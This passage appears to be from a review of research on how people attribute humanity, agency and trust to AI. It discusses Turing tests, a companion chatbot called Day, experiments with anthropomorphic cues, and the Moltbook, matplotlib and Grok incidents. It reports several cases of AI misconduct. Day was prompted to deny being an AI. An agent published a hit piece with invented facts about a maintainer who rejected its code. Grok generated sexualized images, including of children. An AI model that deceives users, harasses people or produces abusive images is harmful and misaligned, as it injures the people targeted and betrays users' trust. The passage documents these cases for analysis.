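Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. In 396 games, 205 new participants faced LLaMa and GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. They report that three systems reached at least 50% across both experiments. Only two did so in the five-minute games, so the third must be GPT-5 in the 15-minute games.

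A preregistered test in Finland, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), started from the expectation that the Finnish language and culture would make imitation harder, but they apparently didn't. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three judges couldn't decide. The judges who decided were right 52% of the time, but with so few games the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The result is consistent with the American ones but doesn't add much precision.

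### People taken for machines

Judges also mistake humans for machines. This is sometimes called the confederate effect, after the human "confederates" in the Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest. In 2003, two of the contest's judges rated the same woman as definitely a machine.

Judges in Jones and Bergen's games had to decide which of two partners was human, so whenever they chose the machine, they also called a real person a machine. Tests with a single partner are better evidence that people mistake humans for machines, because the judge is free to call everyone human.

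*Who are you?* (2026) describes a Turing test in which judges rated real people as human only 66% of the time. It also describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot, so they must have been right more than 68% of the time when the partner was a person.

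When judging speech, listeners can mistake people for machines more often than machines for people. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners misjudged about 30% of spoken dialogues between two people, but only 16% of those between a person and a machine. The nine AI models that judged the same recordings were less accurate, averaging 45% against 73% for the human listeners.

Some of these mistakes probably come from what people expect of a machine. Someone who spells well and knows a lot will look artificial to a judge who treats typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. As personas get better at imitating typos, judges who rely on typos will more often mistake machines for people and people for machines.

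### A month with Day

A Turing test is too short for people to get to know the machine. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) studied what happens when people have longer to form an impression. They built a chatbot called Day and had 22 adults talk to it over several weeks in the summer of 2025. On average, participants chatted for 3.4 hours, spread over nearly nine sessions and 26 days.

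Day ran on two language models. At the start of each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro processed everything the participant had written so far and produced a psychological profile, tips on how to talk to that person, a list of memories, and goals for the session. One goal was to explore why a participant who read people so well found it hard to set boundaries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then used this material to write Day's messages.

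Participants decided when to open and close a chat, but Day was built to take the lead once they were there. It wrote the first message and followed one of two strategies:

- **Vertical:** Day stayed on a subject, asked probing questions and kept going when the participant tried to deflect them.
- **Horizontal:** Day followed the participant's cues, got "bored" and jumped to new subjects.

The researchers switched everyone from the vertical version to the horizontal one on July 22 and back on August 22. Eighteen of the 22 participants encountered both versions without knowing there were two.

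The prompt also told Day to present itself as human, although the consent form had told participants it was an AI. When a historian asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI and said, "I'm just Day". Presenting Day as human mostly backfired. Five participants objected when Day described doing physical things, such as making coffee. A student of Korean literature said that Day's claim to have eaten lunch should have made the conversation more immersive but "had the opposite effect".

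### "A mind of its own"

The same student said of Day, "It has a mind of its own." An engineering student used similar words and explained what she meant. When she was upset, ChatGPT agreed with her and she would "continue to spiral", but Day told her it was more curious about something else.

That remark fits the horizontal strategy, in which the prompt instructed Day to get bored and want to learn new things, so what she took for independence was probably Day following its prompt. The literature student asked Day to say "partner" instead of "boyfriend", but Day kept using "boyfriend", saying that "partner" felt too formal. Yun and colleagues note that such a failure to adapt could itself look like agency.

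Eleven participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. In a sense they were right, since it had a written list of goals that they couldn't see. The researchers had set the general strategy, but Gemini automatically selected the goals for each session, and Claude wrote the messages. Day therefore had more actual agency than GPT-4.5 had in the Turing test. Day could only send text, but its messages influenced what people did. One man went to a bookstore with his girlfriend because Day had suggested it, and others stopped to meditate in the middle of a chat.

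Participants attributed more to Day than its agenda, though. Some felt guilty for teasing Day, and a business analyst thought she had hurt its feelings. When Day refused a request, participants tended to think it was setting its own limits. Yun and colleagues weren't sure whether the refusals came from safety training or from instructions added by Anthropic. In either case, the refusals probably came from the model's default persona rather than the Day persona added to it.

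### What changed when participants saw the instructions

In a 40-minute interview at the end, the researchers first went through each participant's chats and showed them excerpts from other people's. Then they revealed Day's strategies, goals and memories, and its profile of the participant. Yun and colleagues report that this changed how all 22 participants saw their earlier conversations, though in different ways.

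Eleven participants reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One had believed that Day "learned I didn't want to go deeper", but found out that horizontal Day never went deeper with anyone. Three laughed at themselves for having changed their behavior to influence it.

The reveal made Day seem more powerful to the literature student, who now called it "the mastermind of our conversation". A participant who worked in machine learning said he'd had no idea that it had goals. An accounting consultant didn't care, and said that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to vacuum. Another man was glad that the strategy had kept the conversation lively, but would rather not have known about it, because he would keep looking for "hooks".

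Sixteen participants still credited Day with adapting to them, and people went on saying that it "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". Some of this may be the intentional stance, a convenient way to describe what the program did. Some of it may also have been accurate. Day did adapt to participants, because Gemini rewrote its profile of each one before every session, even if the strategy stayed the same. The reveal corrected some errors but gave participants no reason to stop talking about Day as an agent.

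The study is good evidence of how such impressions arise, but it can't show how common they are. The participants were mostly in their twenties, came through personal contacts and received about $37. Every version of Day had a strategy, so the study had no plain chatbot for comparison. The interviewers also asked whether Day felt "more or less agentic" after the reveal, which invited participants to think in terms of agency.

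A larger randomized study, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 183 people for 21 days. Those with a stronger desire for social connection attributed more human qualities to the chatbot, but lonelier people did not. This refines the theory of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, who counted both the lack of company and the wish for it as motives. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human also reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers did not assign people to see it that way, so either may have influenced the other.

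Yun and colleagues want chatbots to show their strategies to users who ask, and 12 of their participants wanted control over those strategies. One wanted to tell Day to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired".

### Who users think is watching

Participants in the Day study had agreed to take part and knew who was running it, but users of commercial companion chatbots usually know much less about the people behind the persona. Maeda and Stark (2025), in *Anthropomorphism as Social Affordance*, examine cases where such products led to severe harm, including suicide. They argue that developers, designers, companies and users all help to "animate" a chatbot, so none of them can fix the problem alone.

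Stark argues in *Animation and Artificial Intelligence* that ChatGPT is best understood as an animated character, one that people project will and personality onto while the human labor behind it stays out of sight. This view is close to the role-play account but puts more emphasis on the people who made the character.

Freire and colleagues list four features that, according to Maeda and Stark, make chatbots seem social:

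- **Illusory rapport:** users feel that the chatbot knows or remembers them.
- **Performative confidence:** it writes in a self-assured tone.
- **Simulated empathy:** its replies appear to show concern.
- **Illusory oversight:** users assume that the company monitors and moderates conversations more than it may actually do.

The list comes from a conceptual argument, and Maeda and Stark didn't test whether these features make people dependent on a chatbot. The Day study offers some support for the first feature, since thirteen participants became more confident and forthcoming when Day remembered things about them. But Day did keep notes, so the feeling that a chatbot remembers isn't always an illusion. The business analyst found its memory "insane" because no friend would remember so much.

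Illusory oversight differs from the other three because it is a mistake about what people are doing. Someone who thinks that staff are following the conversation underestimates how much the chatbot does on its own, like the manager who assumes that an employee approved every message. The mistake could be dangerous for a user in crisis. She may expect somebody to step in if the chatbot gives bad advice, and when nobody does, she may conclude that the advice is fine.

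People can also overestimate their privacy. Yun and colleagues told participants to write as if they were in a coffee shop where anyone might overhear, and eight held back for privacy. But the engineering student told Day things about her relationship that she kept from her friends. She liked that Day would "take my secrets to the grave", although the consent form said that researchers might analyze her chats.

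## Experiments on whether human-like cues change trust

The Day study had no plain chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether Day's human-like manner led people to confide in it. To find out, researchers must randomly assign people to more and less human-like versions of the same system. Several teams have done this, mostly to test a common warning that a name, a face or a friendly voice makes people trust a machine too much.

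The warning is that human-like cues raise trust and that people end up trusting the machine more than it deserves. Most of the experiments test only whether the cues raise trust, and the recent ones support this less than the older ones did.

"Trust" in these studies can mean what people say about a system or what they do with it, such as following its advice or handing it money. Many studies report differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

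### A talking car and a fire alarm

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, and a second had a car that could steer and control its own speed. A third had the same self-driving car, but the experimenters called it Iris, referred to it as female and gave it a recorded human voice. The voice explained the car's features to the third group, while the experimenter read much the same script to the second.

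On the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. Iris's passengers stayed calmer than those in the unnamed self-driving car. Their heart rates rose less, and students who watched the videos thought they looked less startled (*d* = 0.68 for the two measures combined). But Iris's passengers didn't report significantly more trust in the car when asked. Waytz and colleagues averaged all the measures into one score and reported more trust in Iris overall (*d* = 0.48).

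People's calmness is weaker evidence of trust than that score suggests. A pleasant voice might relax them without changing their opinion of the car's driving, and neither bodily measure shows how willing they were to let the car drive.

Two years later, in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each participant in an ordinary task, then simulated a fire with artificial smoke and an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot in the simulated emergency, although half of them had just seen it guide them badly. Computerworld (2016) reported that in other experiments without the emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

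The only way the researchers found to stop people from following the robot was to have it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* The participants may have guessed that they weren't in danger, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

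If the participants did believe the fire was real, this is clearer evidence of undeserved trust than the Iris study, because the robot was wrong and they had reason to doubt it. But it isn't evidence about human-like cues, because the researchers varied the robot's mistakes and not its human-likeness. A less human-like machine might have misled just as many people.

### Chatbots with names, voices and warm manners

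Some critics object to describing AI in human-like language, such as saying that a program "knows" or "decides". In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested such wording on 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the UK. They invented 16 products and described each in both human-like and plain language. Participants saw pairs of similar products, one described each way, and chose the one they would trust more.

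When people imagined using the product themselves, they chose the one with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51%. They preferred human-like descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems. They preferred plain descriptions of drones in the first of two rounds but not the second. With so many comparisons, a few of these differences probably arose by chance.

Because participants had to choose one product, the study can't show how much they trusted either. Several said they had picked the lesser of two evils. Plain wording also misled one participant, who said they would trust an email assistant called Cameron with personal data "more than any AI". The description said that Cameron ran on "automatic pattern matching", and the participant hadn't realized that this was AI.

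In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults ask a simulated language model 20 fixed questions on subjects such as drug doses and the safe temperature for cooked chicken. Its answers began either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". About half the participants also heard a synthetic female voice read the answers.

People who heard a voice rated the answers as more accurate, although the words were identical. But they didn't rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were no less likely to say they would check the answers elsewhere. The word "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 1,530 people, again found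 that a voice raised perceived accuracy and that "I" had no general effect. Adults under 27 trusted the system less than older participants did, but the voice affected all generations similarly.

These participants only gave ratings. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) also measured behavior. In its main experiment, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects, knowing it was a language model. The most human-like version had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, an informal style, uneven response times and a warm manner. The plainest version had a robot emoji, answered at a steady speed and kept to the facts.

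Participants then played a trust game with the chatbot, in which a player hands over some points in the hope that the other player will return more. People entrusted almost exactly the same amount to both versions (*d* = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect as small as 0.2 in either direction. However, they sent more messages to the human-like version (*d* = 0.25).

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people asked a simulated chatbot adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a human photo or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or was a numbered bot, and wrote in a friendly or machine-like style. None of these cues, alone or together, significantly changed people's trust in its competence or their emotional trust in it.

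The table sets out what each cue did:

| Study | Cue | Did the system seem more human? | Did people say they trusted it more? | Did they act as if they did? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waytz and colleagues | Name, gender and voice | Yes (*d* = 0.65) | Not significantly | They were calmer in a crash (*d* = 0.68) |
| Inie and colleagues | Human-like description | Not measured | No (51% against 49%) | Not measured |
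| Cohn and colleagues (2024) | Voice | Yes, by less than 1 point out of 25 | Only in rating its answers as more accurate | Not measured |
| Cohn and colleagues (2024) | The word "I" | No | Only about medication | Not measured |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Name, style and warmth | Yes, by 0.39 on a 5-point scale | No | No (*d* = 0.002) |
| Reani and colleagues | Photo, name and style | Yes (*d* = 0.35 between the extremes) | No | Not measured |

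In most of these studies, the cues made the system seem a little more human but did not raise overall trust in it. One likely reason is that even the plain chatbots wrote fluent sentences, which may be the strongest cue. In an earlier survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed not to pretend to be human, and almost 68% still rated it as humanlike. Asked what made it seem human or not, they most often mentioned the flow of the conversation. Fewer than 0.5% brought up consciousness, although 75% had called the chatbot conscious when a question suggested it. Adding a human name to a fluent chatbot may therefore have less effect than adding a name and a voice to a car.

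The experiments show that adding human-like cues to a chatbot that already talks like a person does little to increase trust, but this doesn't mean that human-likeness has no effect on trust.

### Seeming clever and seeming to feel

Even when the cues did not change trust, people who saw a system as more human tended to trust it more. In the study of financial advice, perceived human-likeness correlated with trust in the adviser's competence (0.39) and with emotional trust (0.59). Reani and colleagues treat this perception as the "effective dose" of human-likeness, because the same photo affects people differently.

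But people who like an adviser may rate it highly on everything. Cohn and colleagues also found a link between human-likeness and trust in 2024, but competence was one of the five qualities in their human-likeness score, so the score partly measured trust.

Good performance can also make a system seem more human. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people translations from a tool with no face, voice or persona. Some translations stayed close to the original, while others were easier to read but left more out. For simple stories, people who saw the faithful translations trusted the tool more and thought it was better able to understand and plan.

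Researchers learn more by asking which mental capacities people see in a machine than by using a single score for human-likeness. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, participants saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their answer. They also rated ChatGPT on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, and ten related to feeling, such as fear and happiness.

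People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched to its answer more often. Among those who thought it had almost no feelings, people who rated its intelligence ten points higher out of 100 switched about three percentage points more often. People who thought it had more feelings switched somewhat less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an emotional adviser may seem volatile or biased, at least on questions of fact.

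People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25) but were slightly less likely to take its advice (a correlation of −0.10). Questionnaire answers alone would have suggested that believing a machine is conscious leads people to rely on it.

By contrast, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, found that warmth and an apparent grasp of other people's thoughts and feelings predicted both trust and perceived human-likeness across more than 2,000 interactions. Competence predicted trust but not human-likeness. The two studies may be compatible, because a chatbot can treat people warmly without convincing them that it feels anything. Warmth is also more useful in a conversation about a personal problem than in answering a factual question.

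A cue's effect on trust probably depends on which of these beliefs it changes. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that a description alone can change them. A friendly style might make a financial adviser seem kinder but less professional, leaving trust unchanged. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, the cues did not change how competent or intelligent the chatbot seemed, which may be why people did not entrust it with more points.

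Results on perceived risk are similarly mixed. Reani and colleagues found that people who saw the adviser as more human thought the investment slightly riskier overall (a correlation of 0.10). These people also trusted the adviser's competence more, and people with more of that trust thought its recommendation less risky. The paper's abstract emphasizes this reassuring effect of trust, but something else outweighed it.

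Human-likeness was linked to higher perceived risk, apart from any effect through trust, mainly among participants who said they knew a lot about finance. For them, each extra point of human-likeness on a seven-point scale went with 0.16 points more perceived risk. For those who said they knew little, the figure was 0.04, which could easily be chance. Experienced investors may find a chatty adviser suspicious. The evidence for a difference between the groups is weak, though, because participants rated their own knowledge and the difference was not significant in the main regression.

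### Why an agent might earn less trust than a tool

The management scholars Vanneste and Puranam argue that making AI seem more human can lower trust. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* summarizes their theory that people need to trust someone only if that person could choose to act against them. A machine that seems to think and choose for itself therefore raises the possibility of betrayal, whereas a tool can only fail. People dislike betrayal more than an equally harmful accident, so they have a reason to be wary of such a machine.

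The same machine may also seem more capable and better intentioned, so the theory allows trust to move either way. A simple formula shows how. Let *p* be the chance that a user thinks the system will fail, *B* the benefit if it works, *L* the loss if it fails and *T* the extra pain of feeling betrayed. Relying on it is then worth

*(1 − p) × B − p × (L + T)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *B* is $10 and *L* is $50. The user thinks that a plain tool has a 10% chance of failing and can't betray her, so relying on it is worth $9 − $5, or $4. A human-like version seems more competent, so she puts its chance of failing at 8%. If betrayal didn't matter to her, relying on this version would be worth $5.20. But if feeling betrayed would be as bad as losing another $40 (*T* = $40), it is worth only $2, so she trusts it less than the plain tool even though she thinks it is more competent. With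 these figures, the human-like cue lowers her trust whenever *T* is above $15.

Vanneste and Puranam also argue that apparent agency changes *whom* people trust. People judge the company that made a system when it looks like a tool, but judge the system itself when it looks like an agent, because "the more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are." If so, a human-like design could divert attention from the maker even if total trust stayed the same.

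None of the experiments described here properly tests the betrayal argument. The intelligence ratings in the ChatGPT study included choosing, deciding and planning, which are close to what Vanneste and Puranam mean by agency, and people who gave higher ratings relied on ChatGPT more. That counts against a simple version of the theory, but few people would feel betrayed by a wrong answer about Colombia. People also blamed Iris less for the crash than the unnamed self-driving car (*d* = 0.44), but another driver was at fault, so Iris hadn't let anyone down.

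A study of gambling machines offers some indirect support. As Reani and colleagues describe it, human eyes made the machines seem riskier to people who felt powerless and less risky to people who felt powerful. The eyes may have made the machines seem like agents with their own aims, which would worry people who felt unable to control them.

The trust game comes closest to a real test of trust, because the other player can keep the points. Its null result could mean that the cues had no effect, or that they increased both confidence in the chatbot and fear of betrayal, and the two effects canceled out. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by offering some participants a lottery with the same odds instead of the chatbot, since a lottery can't betray anyone.

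### Brazil and Japan

An average across countries can also hide opposite reactions. In Brazil, people who used a more human-like chatbot said they trusted it more, and they were more likely to want to use AI again and to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the version with a name and an informal style but without the warm manner lowered all three.

The Japanese result is surprising because some scholars expected Japan's religious traditions, which attribute spirit to objects, to make people there more open to human-like machines. Buddhist priests, for example, have held funerals for robot dogs. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that familiarity with human-like machines may have made Japanese participants quicker to notice something inauthentic.

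Animistic beliefs about objects may also have different effects in different cultures. In research that Freire and colleagues describe, East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs were more likely to attribute thought, but not emotion, to robots, while Western participants with stronger animistic beliefs were more likely to attribute emotion, but not thought. If apparent thought and apparent emotion affect trust differently, the same cue could have different results in the two groups.

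These country comparisons are exploratory. Each version had only about 100 participants per country. The researchers also made 108 estimates, covering the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries, and about five would look significant by chance even if the cues had no effect. The comparisons are fairly good evidence that a result from one country may not hold in another, but not that Brazilians in general trust human-like machines and Japanese people don't.

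### More trust is different from worse calibration

If a voice makes people follow a system's advice more often, that is good when the system is usually right and people had been too cautious, but bad when it is usually wrong. To tell which, researchers have to vary how reliable the system is as well as how human it seems. The cue experiments described above didn't vary reliability, since every version gave equally good answers, drove equally well or was imaginary.

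A suitable experiment would have four groups, with either a plain or a human-like system that is either reliable or unreliable. Participants would answer questions with two options, see the system's choice and decide whether to switch. Only the disagreements matter. Let the reliable system be right in 80% of them and the unreliable one in 20%. If people follow the system in a share *f* of disagreements and it is right in a share *r* of them, then, provided they can't tell its good advice from its bad,

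*share of correct answers = f × r + (1 − f) × (1 − r)*

The numbers in this table are invented. They show three results that the experiment might produce:

| Version | Follow the reliable system | Follow the unreliable system | Average following | Average correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 40% | 50% | 56% |
| Human-like, result A | 75% | 55% | 65% | 56% |
| Human-like, result B | 90% | 40% | 65% | 65% |
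| Human-like, result C | 65% | 65% | 65% | 50% |

In each result, the human-like cue makes people follow the systems 15 points more often on average, so a study that measured only trust would find the same effect every time, but the consequences differ. In result A, people do better with the reliable system and worse with the unreliable one, and the two changes cancel out. They would gain overall if most of the systems they met were reliable. In result B, they follow the reliable system more often and the unreliable one no more than before. Critics fear result C, in which people no longer distinguish between the two systems and do no better than chance.

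The ChatGPT study can show who relied on the advice, but not whether relying on it was wise. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was about as accurate as people's own answers, so it was right in about half of disagreements. When *r* is 0.5, the formula gives 50% correct answers in these cases, whatever *f* is. People switched in 58% of disagreements, and their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.7% to 63.1%.

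Two older studies hint at which result is likely. Cohn and colleagues (2024) describe a 2018 experiment in which people invested money with a system that spoke in different British accents. They invested more when it had a standard southern accent than when it had a regional one, but only if it paid good returns. This resembles result B, although the standard accent makes a voice sound more prestigious rather than more human. Colombatto and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people were slower to lose trust in a human-like agent after seeing it make mistakes, which is closer to result C.

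Xiao, Ng and colleagues argue in *Humanizing Machines* (2025) that designers should match the strength of human-like cues to a system's competence. In the invented experiment, only the reliable system would get the human-like design. Even under result A, people would then follow the reliable system more often without trusting the unreliable one any more. The policy would depend on companies admitting which of their systems were unreliable.

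Experience may not correct a user's trust either. In the translation study, people saw the original and the translation side by side. They rated the faithful version higher when the text was a simple story, but not when it was difficult literary or philosophical prose. An experiment on calibration should therefore include hard material, since people are more likely to need help with it and less able to judge the help they get.

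An experiment should also vary what the system does without approval. Apart from the self-driving cars and the evacuation robot, the systems in these experiments only talked, and each participant decided what to do next. A friendly name could lead a user to assume that an email assistant will ask before sending, even if it doesn't change her opinion of the assistant's accuracy, and none of these trust scores would detect that mistake.

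## Moltbook, the matplotlib agent and Grok's apology: uncertainty about who acted

Unlike researchers in a laboratory, readers on the internet usually don't know which text a machine produced or what instructions it had. They have to guess whether a program acted alone, followed an order or passed on a person's words. In three incidents from the winter of 2025–26, many people were too confident in their guesses.

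### Moltbook: 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style social network for AI agents only. Within days, its accounts were debating whether they were conscious, announcing a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described it as "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

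The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work on a schedule and keep the same identity from one session to the next. Each agent had a text file called SOUL.md that described its personality. Moltbook supplied another file with instructions for using the site and suggested subjects, such as "share something you helped your human with today". At intervals of four hours or more, an agent started up, read some posts, decided whether to write anything and shut down again.

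The security company Wiz discovered that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 each, and that nothing stopped one person from registering a million more. The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI. A post could therefore come about in several ways, which looked the same to a reader:

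| How the post came about | Who chose the subject | Who wrote the words |
|---|---|---|
| A person sent it directly to the site | The person | The person |
| An owner told an agent to post about something | The owner | The language model |
| An agent woke up and followed the site's suggestions | Moltbook | The language model |
| An agent woke up and responded to what it read | The language model, guided by its personality file | The language model |

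Wiz concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots". Wiz's figures show that Moltbook had exaggerated its population, but not who wrote the posts. Someone with 88 agents is unlikely to be typing for all of them. Many accounts also did little or nothing. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted only about 185,000 active agents, which had produced over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

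### What the timing of posts can show

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate scheduled posts from prompted ones by their timing. An agent that posts only when it wakes up should leave fairly even gaps between posts, while an owner who prompts it at odd moments makes the gaps uneven. Li measured this with

*coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap*

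Gaps between posts of 4, 4, 8 and 4 hours have a coefficient of variation of about 0.35. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 17 hours have the same average but a coefficient of about 1.39. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between. The other 82% of accounts had too few posts to classify.

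Timing alone can't prove that these labels are correct. An agent that wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time scores about 0.7, although nobody is prompting it. A single interruption can raise the score further, as 20 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours give 1.44. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach, so the results depend on how the calculation treats that gap. Conversely, an owner can make an agent post advertisements at perfectly regular times.

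Li's main check on the method was the shutdown, after which a person had to renew each agent's credentials. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterward, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But an early return shows that an agent had an attentive owner, who may still have let it write posts without direction.

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines and found that none had started with a clearly regular account. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Li could classify the timing of only four of the six accounts that started them. If 15.3% of accounts are regular, a random sample of four would include no regular accounts about 51% of the time. Li also treated the absurd humor of the first Crustafarian post ("63 Prophet seats remain") as a sign of a human author, though a language model could easily have written it.

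The evidence that people shaped what the public saw is stronger. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced some viral screenshots to human marketing accounts and found that others showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook. Agents often wrote about "my human", but that phrase came from the site's instruction file. Four accounts posted about a third of the comments Li collected, almost all of them on February 5. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments typically came 12 seconds apart. Such flooding is highly automatic but involves hardly any choice by an agent.

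*When Agents Talk* (2026), a security analysis, concludes that Moltbook agents "are not fully autonomous" because people write the files that define their beliefs and posting rules, though it acknowledges that some owners give their agents a lot of latitude. People and the site therefore set the goals, at least in outline, and the agents woke on an automatic schedule. Language models probably wrote most of the words, given the volume. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), the busiest account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, though the researchers didn't verify that every account was non-human. It is still unknown how often agents raised subjects that nobody had suggested.

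### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent had submitted a small change meant to make the software faster. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. According to Willison (2026), who blogs about software, the agent responded with a link to a post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

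The agent's post was about 1,100 words long and included invented facts. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link to its post instead of his. The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the article, and the reporter apologized and took responsibility. Shambaugh noted that readers knew whom to blame for the false quotations, but at that point nobody knew who owned MJ Rathbun.

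### What the owner said

The owner came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the project a "social experiment". *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* reproduces the statement. The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog frequently about its work. The agent largely managed its own schedule. When it reported that someone had commented on its code, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

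The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the owner replied only, "you should act more professional". The owner didn't explain why the agent kept running for another six days.

The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", along with one not to be an asshole. The file also allowed the agent to edit the text, and the owner didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. He had expected elaborate tricks for getting around a model's safety training, but found a short character description in plain English.

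Shambaugh set out three explanations and gave his odds for each:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or review | 75% | It researched and wrote faster than a person could, and the owner denies involvement |
| The owner ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The owner is anonymous, could message the agent at any time and waited days to come forward |
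| A person wrote it, or prompted it in an ordinary chat window | 5% | Nobody had seen an agent make this kind of attack before |

The activity record is the best evidence against the last explanation. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. But the record hardly helps to distinguish between the other two explanations, because one short message from the owner could have started the attack without interrupting the pattern. Rating one at 75% and the other at 20% therefore depends heavily on the owner's account, and the owner has an obvious reason to play down their part. A full log of the messages between owner and agent could show which is right, but the owner hasn't published one.

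Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference to everyone else whether the owner or the agent was responsible, since either way harassment has become easy and hard to trace. That is true of the harm, but who was responsible affects which safeguards would work. A rule that agents must get approval before publishing might have stopped the attack if the agent acted alone, but not if the owner ordered it, because the owner would have approved.

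Even on the account most favorable to the owner, a person set the broad goal, gave the agent a blog and told it not to ask before replying. The agent chose Shambaugh as its subject, wrote the post and published it. That gives it much more actual agency than any chatbot in the trust experiments.

### Grok's apology

The third incident involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that posts publicly on his social network, X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. Some of its images showed children. Users chose what to ask for, and Grok made and posted the images without anyone at xAI approving each one.

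On January 1, Grok's account posted a message that began "Dear Community". It expressed deep regret for an image, made on December 28, of two young girls, blamed "a failure in safeguards" and said that xAI "is reviewing to prevent future issues". Newsweek reported that Grok had apologized, and CNBC reported that Grok was fixing its safeguards. The Guardian attributed the promise of improvements to xAI.

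The company had issued no such statement. Ball (2026) explains in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* that a user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology". Reuters had asked xAI's press office for comment and received the reply "legacy media lies". Reuters then apparently mistook Grok's apology for a fuller reply, and other outlets adapted its story.

Newsweek and The Guardian made opposite mistakes. Newsweek's headline over-attributed by crediting a program with remorse, while The Guardian's under-attributed by crediting people at xAI with a promise that a program had generated. The Guardian's mistake was arguably worse, because the headline implied that someone was dealing with the problem.

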